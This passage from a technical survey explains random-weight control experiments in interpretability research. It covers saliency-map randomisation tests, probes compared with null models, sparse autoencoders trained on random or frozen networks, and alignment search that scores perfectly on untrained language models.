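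Part of the explanation is that the intact lower layers still limit which pixels can matter. Binder and colleagues also proved a result about the pixels to which those layers respond strongly. Suppose that a unit with random weights receives some large activations and some small ones, and that each large activation is at least *K* times any small one. The probability that the small ones together contribute more than the large ones is

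*P*(*Z* ≥ *K*), where *Z* follows a Cauchy distribution with scale √(number of small activations / number of large activations)

With equal numbers and *K* = 10, this is about 3 per cent. With four times as many small activations as large ones, it is only about 6 per cent. The regions that strongly activated the trained lower layers will therefore probably dominate the output of the random upper layers too, so a faithful map should still highlight them.

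An experiment with VGG-16, an older image classifier, fits this account. The researchers kept the layers up to layer 12, randomised the rest five times, and made LRP maps each time. Faces, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed prominent in the maps, while grass and a lake's surface stayed irrelevant. Maps of the activations at layer 12 already had much the same pattern.

Some networks also have *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, as the residual stream does in a language model, so randomising a single layer leaves much of the output intact. In ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after this kind of randomisation were clearly correlated, and one LRP map hardly changed because most of it came through the skip connection. This was the correct result, since the network was still doing much of what it did before.

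The other part of the explanation is the advantage that noise has on measures of change. SSIM contains the factor

(2*σ*_AB + *C*) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C*)

where *σ*_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so this factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps can score well for a reason unrelated to their dependence on the weights.

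Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but cannot rank the methods whose maps do change. They also consider occlusion an imperfect standard, because a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training. Their argument about surviving lower layers explains why a good map might stay similar halfway through the cascade, but not why Guided Backprop's maps stayed similar even when every layer was random.

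### The choice of task

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) offers an explanation that also covers fully random networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may highlight it too. The two maps then look alike because of the image, whichever method made them. Most ImageNet photographs also show one centred object. In causal terms, the task is a *confounder* because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses for the test.

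They therefore designed tasks that require a trained network to use a part of the image that a random network isn't expected to favor. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. They also joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend on only one of the two. These tasks also serve as positive controls, because a network can do well on them only by using the relevant object.

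On all of these tasks, Guided Backprop and the plain gradient each produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map covered the espresso, while the random network's map covered both.

This result rests on two methods and on example maps that the researchers compared by eye. Even so, it shows that Guided Backprop does not behave like an edge detector, which would have marked both objects every time. The 2018 finding still matters to anyone using the method on ordinary photographs. If a trained and a random network give nearly the same map there, the map reveals little about what the trained one learned. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass once the task is well chosen, the check may be too weak to help choose between them.

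### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström et al. (2023) proposed two new versions of the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) examined them in more detail in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both avoid the problem of lower layers keeping their trained weights, either by randomising from the input upwards or by comparing only the intact network with a fully random one.

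*Smooth MPRT* (model parameter randomisation test) reduces the advantage that noise gives a method. It adds slight noise to the image 50 times and averages each network's maps before comparing the two networks. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, while Guided Backprop's scores barely changed. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounted for some of the differences but far from all of them.

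*Efficient MPRT* does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy *ξ*, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative increase

*q* = (*ξ*(map of random network) − *ξ*(map of trained network)) / *ξ*(map of trained network)

A faithful method should give a positive *q*. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so its map should contain less information. Pure noise should score about zero, because it is equally disordered for both networks, and an edge detector scores exactly zero. The formula therefore identifies both kinds of useless map, but *q* does not depend on where the scores are. If randomisation moved all the high scores from a bird to the branch beside it, *q* would also be zero, although the explanation would have changed completely.

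The new measure changed the ranking of methods considerably, moving Guided Backprop above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. A deliberately random map ranked lower than it had on the original test, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below it. Hedström and colleagues also scored each test's reliability by checking whether its results stay stable under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings, often by less than the variation between runs, and no test came near the maximum score of 1.

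Hedström and colleagues count all ten attribution methods as passing the yes-or-no version of the test, because all ten changed at least somewhat under randomisation. Guided Backprop had failed it in 2018. The results differ largely because whether a method passes depends on how much change a researcher requires.

### The test in 2025 and 2026

Papers that introduce attribution methods now routinely include the randomisation test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation measures, lists it as a test of fidelity that researchers could apply to any kind of explanation, given a suitable similarity measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting attributions, describes the test as necessary but not sufficient.

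The criticisms have changed practice unevenly. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses Efficient MPRT. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises layers from the top down, from the bottom up and individually, using a software library that offers all three options. But *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) follows the 2018 procedure, randomising from the top down and using unsigned correlations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats a larger change in the map as a sign of stronger sensitivity to the learned weights, the kind of ranking Binder and colleagues advise against.

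*Playing the network backward* (2026) cites the criticism but applies only part of it. It leaves out SSIM because image structure and activation scales can survive when a network is randomised from the top layer down. That problem comes from how the network is randomised, so it would affect any similarity measure. The paper largely avoids it by reporting results for fully random networks, but one of its two remaining measures is the rank correlation without signs.

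The result of a randomisation test can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a classifier that produces its own map. After full randomisation, the old and new maps shared only 11 per cent of their top tenth of patches, about what chance would give. Yet their cosine similarity was 0.96, which on its own would suggest that almost nothing had changed. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values, and the paper warns against relying on it alone.

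*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of disease detection in crops, shows how easily people can still misread a failure. On 40 pictures of apple leaves, it reports these rank correlations between the original maps and those after cascading randomisation:

| Part randomised | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

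The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map comes from low-level structure in the image and does not depend on what the classifier learned. But the images were the same in every row, so if their structure alone had produced the similarity, it should have stayed high when the whole network was random. Instead, it fell to 0.26. The similarity more likely came from the earlier blocks' learned weights, which were still in place in the first two rows. For the fully random network, the two methods' scores differ by only 0.08, and without a reference value for unrelated maps, it is unclear whether either score indicates real similarity.

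## Random-weight controls for probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes suit random-weight controls better than attribution maps do, because a probe returns an accuracy. Another draw of the random weights might give a different accuracy, so a researcher can repeat the measurement on many random networks and count how often one does as well as the trained network. Sparse autoencoders also come with scores, but it is less clear what those scores measure.

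### A p-value from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out the test for any method that returns a score:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record the score.
2. Build *B* null models, run exactly the same method on each, and record their scores.
3. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network. If there are *k* of them, then *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

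The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the random networks' scores. The trained network is then equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network among the draws. Without this correction, *p* could be zero, which no finite number of random networks can justify.

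With *B* = 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so twenty are enough for a result below 0.05 only if the trained network beats all of them. If one random network does as well, *p* rises to 2/21, about 0.095. With *B* = 100, the smallest *p* is about 0.0099, and *p* stays below 0.05 even if four random networks match the trained one. The test keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any *B*, but a larger *B* makes it better at detecting a modest advantage.

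Random-weight controls replace the usual comparison with chance, because even a network that has learned nothing can pass that test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a fully random copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and correlated its activations with whether each review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant, but only because so many were tested, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The same correction would not help with a probe that really predicts the labels from a random network's activations.

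The choice of null model also depends on the method being tested. Randomly rotating the activations at the layer under study, without changing the network, suits methods that examine individual neurons but is useless for ordinary linear probes. A linear probe's weights can be rotated to match, so its accuracy stays the same, every null model ties with the trained network, and *p* is always 1.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

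*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with *B* = 100 and tenfold cross-validation. Tenfold cross-validation trains the probe on nine tenths of the data, scores it on the remaining tenth, and repeats until each tenth has been used for scoring.

| Property | Network | Null models | Compared with guessing | Compared with the null models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
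| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | All weights random | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | All weights random | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Trained embeddings, random layers | Far better, even for the embeddings alone | Better by the final layers |

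For sentiment, the researchers averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained one linear probe per layer. At a threshold of 0.05, the negative result means that at every layer, at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one. A random BERT can do this because it still gives each word its own vector, and the average preserves some information about which words occurred. The probe can learn that the vectors for "awful" and "boring" go with bad reviews.

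The experiment undermines claims that BERT computes sentiment when they rest only on a probe that beats guessing, but it does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The probe fit 768 weights on about 900 sentences, so its accuracy was probably noisy, and the trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers.

The part-of-speech probes worked on single words from 500 sentences. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can recognise a word can often identify its part of speech. The paper therefore cautions against concluding that the early and late layers lack part-of-speech information. The comparison measures how much the trained network adds to what the probe can already get from the words. The paper also suggests trying a property that a linear probe cannot read from the words.

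The third experiment re-examines a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each place name and trained a linear probe to predict the place's coordinates from the result. They scored the probe by *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. *R*² was about 0.45 for the trained embeddings alone and about 0.38 after they had passed through all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, but by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations because the random networks' scores hardly varied.

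Randomizing every weight tests whether training put geographical information anywhere in the network. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the layers tests whether the trained layers make that information more accessible to a probe than random layers would. The 0.45 still results from training, since names of nearby places occur in similar texts, but the trained layers did not contribute to it.

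The paper concludes that the model eventually encodes space beyond what is in the embeddings. Beating the null models is not enough to show this, because their random layers lose some of the information in the embeddings. For example, a trained last layer with an *R*² of 0.42 would clearly beat the null models' 0.38 but still be a worse map than the embedding table, which scores 0.45. A claim that the layers build a map therefore also requires comparing them with the embedding table.

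### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap and colleagues made the corresponding comparison for SAEs, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They studied each trained model and three random versions of it: one fully re-randomised, one re-randomised except for the embedding and unembedding tables, and one at initialisation. For each version, they trained a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer they studied, with 100 million tokens of text. They also used the trained model with fresh random token vectors as a control.

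The main question was whether people could interpret the latents. An SAE has far too many latents for anyone to read them all, so researchers use *auto-interpretability*, in which a language model does the reading. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by a procedure called *fuzzing*:

1. A language model, here Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, writes a description of the latent.
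2. The model then gets the description together with passages in which special characters mark certain tokens. In some passages the marks surround tokens on which the latent was active, and in others they surround tokens on which it was not.
3. The model has to identify the passages with correct marks. The score (AUROC) is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

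For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and its three random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's, but did much worse on the control. The pattern held when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the dictionary size.

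The overlap was weaker in the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower relative to the trained one. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific in larger SAEs, which would make their descriptions easier to apply. One of their checks does not fit this idea well. When they trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with twice as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, instead of 64 times as many, the SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar auto-interpretability scores.

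A high average score on a trained model is therefore weak evidence that its SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs capture more from trained models than from random ones. They tested only one family of models and used only one model to write the descriptions. They also point out that a random network performs a simple computation on its input, so an SAE may be capturing that computation correctly.

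One standard measure had to stay out of the comparison. *Loss recovered* shows how well a language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations:

loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_SAE) / (*L*_zero − *L*_original)

Here *L*_original is the model's normal loss, *L*_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and *L*_zero is the loss with zeros in place of the activations. In an invented example, a trained model has losses of 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, so the SAE recovers 7.6 of a possible 8.0, or 95 per cent. A random model predicts badly in all three cases, so its losses might be 10.9, 10.8 and 11.0. The formula then gives 200 per cent, but only by dividing one accidental difference by another, so a random model's score can't help to calibrate this measure.

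### Latents that respond to one token

Heap and colleagues had expected the latents of random models to be simpler, and looked for a measure that would show it. They took the passages on which a latent was most active and worked out what share *p*ₜ of its total activation fell on each token *t* of the vocabulary. They then calculated the entropy of these shares:

*H* = −sum over *t* of *p*ₜ · log *p*ₜ

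A latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to four different tokens has an entropy of log 4, or 2 bits if the logarithm has base 2.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so deeper latents responded to a wider range of tokens. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. In one of the paper's low-entropy examples, from a fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, a latent responds to "Stark" in the town name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero name Tony Stark. In the model at initialisation, a latent for "trainers" responds to the shoes, to people who teach tennis and to medical training equipment. Responding to a token regardless of context requires only the token's own vector, which random layers pass along.

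Entropy cannot serve as a test by itself, because the control had the highest entropy of all. Its latents responded to many unrelated tokens, and their descriptions were useless. Entropy and description quality together did distinguish the trained model. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions, but the trained model also had latents that responded to many tokens and still fitted their descriptions. An average description score over all latents hides this group, because latents for single words can raise it as much as latents for ideas.

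Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary and say it does not measure abstractness directly. A latent for a name that the tokeniser splits into three tokens would have fairly high entropy without being abstract. A latent for a single meaning of "bank" would have an entropy of 0, even though the model has to use context to recognise that meaning.

### Why random activations can look sparse

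An SAE works well on activations that are sums of a few directions from a large set. Activations have this structure in *superposition*, where a network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions and gives each feature its own direction. The directions overlap, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at once. Heap and colleagues consider two ways a random network could produce such activations.

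The first is that the text already has this structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose that an input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of many features, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of the matrix *D* are their directions. If a layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The features *z* stay the same, but their directions change from the columns of *D* to those of *WD*. An SAE trained on the output can find the new directions as it would have found the old ones. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so this argument covers only part of what a transformer does.

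The second possibility is that random layers make activations sparser than their inputs. To test this, Heap and colleagues made structured artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five active at a time, and a comparison set of random noise with the same mean and spread. They put both through a small random MLP and trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. The SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct the structured inputs than the noise inputs. This difference was much smaller for the outputs, which suggests that the random MLP's outputs are fairly sparse whatever its input. In a test with word vectors, the SAEs also did better on the MLP's outputs than on its inputs, for both the real vectors and the matching noise.

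The researchers leave open which process matters more in a random transformer. Their experiments with noise mainly concern reconstruction. For a latent to be describable in terms of text, it must also respond to the same words each time, and descriptions do badly in the control with fresh random vectors, which removes that consistency. But this control changes only the input and keeps the trained weights. The study does not include a random transformer that also receives fresh random vectors, which would show how much sparse structure random layers can create by themselves.

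### Controls that did tell the networks apart

Other SAE studies have found clear differences between trained and random networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues report that auto-interpretability scores separated the trained transformer from a random one. This agrees with the wider gap they found in their own smallest models, and it means that the score can distinguish trained from random networks for at least some language models.

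The sharpest separation between trained and random-weight models comes from board games. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small GPT models, one trained on transcripts of 16 million chess games and the other on transcripts of 20 million Othello games. Although the transcripts list only moves and never show the board, the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time, and a linear probe can read the position of the pieces from its activations almost perfectly. The researchers therefore knew in advance what a good SAE ought to find, such as a latent that is active exactly when a knight is on f3.

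They scored the SAEs in two ways, both using F1, a classification measure that is high only if a latent is active in most of the right positions and few of the wrong ones.

- *Coverage* takes every possible fact of the form "this piece is on this square", finds the latent that best detects it, and averages these best F1 scores.
- *Board reconstruction* first uses 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95 per cent precision. In another 1,000 games, it predicts each board from those latents alone and compares the prediction with the real board.

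| Activations from | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The table gives the researchers' best scores. The random networks' coverage is above zero partly because a latent can score above zero on F1 by matching a common fact by chance. In Othello many squares are occupied, so even a latent unrelated to the board will often be active when a given square is occupied. Reconstruction requires 95 per cent precision, which excludes most of these chance matches and so distinguishes trained from random networks much better.

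Heap and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the chess result to the data. In language, useful concepts tend to be rare and to have their own words, so sparse structure in the text corresponds to meaning. In chess, a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, can be common and has no token of its own.

The scores also measure different things. Auto-interpretability scores can be high for any pattern that a language model can describe, even if a latent only responds to the word *papers*. Coverage and reconstruction measure only how well the latents capture the state of the board, which the network has to work out from the whole sequence of moves. In its remarks on parts of speech, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for testing a property that a linear probe cannot simply read from the tokens, and coverage and reconstruction come close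 to doing this. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the data from that of the score. Running auto-interpretability on the chess models could do so, and random networks might well score highly there for latents that respond to a single move.

The board-game result supports the conclusion that when an SAE recovers the board from these networks, it does so because of what they learned in training. The result is less useful for ordinary language models, because researchers can rarely specify in advance what such a model must have computed.

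### Randomising the tool

In all the experiments so far, the researchers damaged the network or its input and trained the probe or SAE as usual. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the language models intact and fixes part of the SAE at random values. This tests whether a score depends on what the SAE learned, whereas a random network tests the role of the network's own learning.

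An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* decides how active each latent is for a given activation vector. The *decoder* assigns each latent a direction and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of these directions. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- In a *Frozen Decoder* SAE, the directions are random and never change, and the encoder learns as usual.
- In a *Frozen Encoder* SAE, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Only its threshold and its direction are learned.
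- In a *Soft-Frozen Decoder* SAE, the directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Most of the results are for SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. Each of these SAEs has 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time. The paper's summary reports that restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

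Interpretability here again means how well a language model can apply descriptions of latents. The probing test finds the single latent that best predicts a property, such as the sentiment of a review. The editing test takes sentences such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". It then checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others.

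The summary makes the restricted SAEs look better than any one of them was. It combines the 0.69 for probing from the Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.55 in editing, with the 0.73 for editing from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.66 in probing. The researchers also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons across two models and three layers, with three training runs for each SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstructing the activations in all 30, at probing in 21, and at editing in 20. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining probing and editing comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs are equal. Still, the small differences count against treating a high score as proof of learning.

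There is also a question about how random the Soft-Frozen Decoder is. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can hardly learn meaningful directions. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the probability that an arbitrary feature lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is correct, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature so closely. If *s* is the starting direction, the rule allows the decoder to learn

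*d* = 0.8*s* + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any direction perpendicular to *s*. In so many dimensions a random *s* is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can choose *u* to lie along the feature and so raise the cosine to about 0.6, roughly thirty times the typical starting value.

The researchers also tried stricter limits, so the paper's figures can be used to check this. For each limit *τ*, the table adds the highest cosine it allows with a feature perpendicular to the starting direction, which is √(1 − *τ*²).

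| Required cosine with the start | Highest cosine with such a feature | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing falls steadily as the directions lose their freedom to move, and drops sharply when they lose it altogether. This suggests that the small learned part of each direction does much of the work, so the editing score does respond to learning in the decoder. Probing behaves differently. It is no worse with completely fixed directions than with the slightly movable ones. (The Frozen Decoder here started from uniformly random directions. The one behind the 0.69 drew its directions from a distribution fitted to real activations, so it contained some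 information about the model from the start.)

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing result to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with a property by chance, and the test picks the best one. The false positives in the dead salmon study arose in a similar way. But Gemma is a trained model, and if its activations encode whether a review is positive, many random mixtures of them will carry some trace of that. A frozen SAE's good probing score therefore counts against the claim that such scores show an SAE's latents to be the model's own units of representation, but it is not evidence that the model learned nothing.

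Away from layer 12, all the SAEs had editing scores close to that of an edit that did nothing. Such an edit would score 0 on changing the chosen fact and 1 on preserving the rest, for an average of 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, fully trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and the restricted ones between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama 3 8B, the range was 0.48 to 0.53. Because even the trained SAEs scored near 0.5, the similar scores at these layers are weak evidence about frozen directions, and the score needs a positive control before a tie can count as evidence.

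To test reconstruction against a known answer, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each input, recovered 43 per cent. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that mostly aren't the true ones. TopK did not show the same advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

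Korznikov and colleagues explicitly direct this criticism at how people evaluate SAEs, not at SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE also train the three restricted versions, use several random seeds, and report the gap on each measure separately. This would expose a score that depends little on what the SAE learned, but not one that depends more on the words in the text than on the model, since every version uses the same trained network. To claim that a latent reflects something the model learned, a researcher would also need to test a random network.

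The scores may be too coarse for some of these comparisons. Chanin audited the test suite that produces the probing and editing scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two other measures in the suite failed so badly that Chanin advises against using them, and the rest varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed. A version of probing was the most reliable measure, but even it had trouble distinguishing variants of the same SAE design. A difference of 0.03 between a frozen SAE and a trained one is therefore hard to interpret in either direction.

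## Random-weight controls for circuits and causal alignment

Probes can pick up information that the network never uses, so methods that intervene on the network, such as activation patching, seemed safer. If copying one head's activation changes the answer from "John" to "Mary", that activation affects the answer, whether the network is trained or random. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers adopted causal methods because of the weaknesses of predictive ones, and the causal methods at first seemed to provide the missing rigour.

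Researchers, however, usually try many interventions to find the set of components, or the directions in activation space, that give the best result. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, different sets. Even if every intervention in the search is sound, the best set may score well only because there were so many candidates. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how well it can score when the network has learned nothing.

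### Interchange intervention accuracy

In *causal abstraction*, a researcher writes an algorithm with intermediate variables and tests whether states inside the network play the roles of those variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a one-variable algorithm for the task with Mary and John. The variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to"), where the algorithm answers B, or ABBA ("A and B … B gave it to"), where it answers A.

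An *interchange intervention* tests this algorithm as follows:

1. Run the network on a base sentence, such as "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", which has the order ABBA.
2. Run it on a source sentence with the order ABAB, such as "Alice and Tom … Alice gave a drink to".
3. Copy the part of the source activations that supposedly holds the variable into the base run, and let the network finish.
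4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now has the names Mary and John with the order ABAB, so it answers "John".

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The prediction is quite specific, since "John" isn't the right answer to either sentence.

The researcher does not know beforehand where the network holds the variable. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds the place by training an *alignment map* *φ*. This is an invertible function that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. The researcher reserves a block of the coordinates for the variable, swaps that block, and converts the result back:

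new activation = *φ*⁻¹(*φ*(base), with the variable's block taken from *φ*(source))

Gradient descent adjusts the map *φ*, with the network's weights fixed, until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's. The researcher then measures IIA on held-out examples.

### Perfect scores on random language models

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the coordinates unchanged, so the block consists of individual neurons, which the researchers added one at a time to minimise the error. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate the activation space so that the block covers any set of perpendicular directions. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network that can bend the space, and adding layers makes it more powerful.

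Sutter and colleagues tried the name task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, making the swaps in the middle layer. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models ever learned the task, but with the non-linear map, IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. For the two smallest models, this negative control scored higher than the fully trained network. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

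The 410-million-parameter model begins to do the task at about training step 3,000. Its IIA depended heavily on the map:

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy, and is close to perfect only after full training |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | High from early on, with a dip at step 1,000 |
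| Non-linear, 8 layers | Close to perfect at every step, including initialisation |

With the eight-layer map, a researcher could not tell from the score whether the model had been trained at all.

A much smaller network gave a similar result. Its task is to take four short vectors and compute (*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄), which is true when both pairs match or neither does. The researchers used a three-layer MLP with 16 units per layer and an algorithm that first works out each equality separately. Each equality's result was a variable with its own block of eight coordinates, so the two together filled the layer. On a random MLP, the best of five runs with the most powerful map had an IIA above 80 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

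The choice of map also changed the conclusions about trained MLPs. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as in Geiger and colleagues' original experiments, which suggests that the two equalities are no longer separately available there. This drop disappeared with the non-linear map.

### How a network that fails the task can pass the test

Sutter and colleagues also prove a theorem about unrestricted maps. It states that for any network and any algorithm for the task, some alignment map makes the two agree under every swap, provided that five assumptions hold:

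1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons in suitable layers to give every variable its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof uses a map *φ* for which each coordinate of *φ*(*h*) identifies the input completely. A swap then usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. Since *φ*⁻¹ can send such a combination anywhere without affecting the real activations, it is defined to send it to an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map works like a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

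The fifth assumption excludes random networks, so the theorem does not explain their perfect scores. The theorem needs this assumption because *φ*⁻¹ undoes *φ* when nothing is swapped, so the network gives its own answer, which is usually wrong if the network is random. IIA on the name task measures answers after a swap, when *φ*⁻¹ has much more freedom. This freedom probably explains how a random Pythia model can score 100 per cent on a task it cannot do. The map can work out the order of the names from the activations, then find an activation that makes the random upper layers output the right name.

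A map of this kind should do badly on cases unlike its training data. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The test with new names could be a useful control if researchers ran it on both trained and random networks. If a map transferred to new names only in the trained network, that would be much better evidence that training had produced the variable.

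### Linear maps have less freedom

For an orthogonal map, the formula for a swap simplifies to

new activation = base + *P*(source − base)

where *P* projects a vector onto the directions in the variable's block. A linear swap can therefore only add part of the difference between two real activations. It can't send a new combination to whatever activation gives the right answer.

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a post on a personal blog, applies the randomisation test for attribution maps to DAS with linear maps. It uses a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for how their key words are related. The best of three runs on the trained model had an IIA of 0.952, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for a fully random BERT, depending on block size.

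The author also randomised the trained model from the top down, making the swaps at layer 9 (counting from 0):

| Part randomised | Task F1 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 9 to 11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Whole network | 0.333 | 0.339 |

With random weights in layer 11, the model could no longer do the task, but IIA was still well above one half, as expected when the layers up to the swap are intact.

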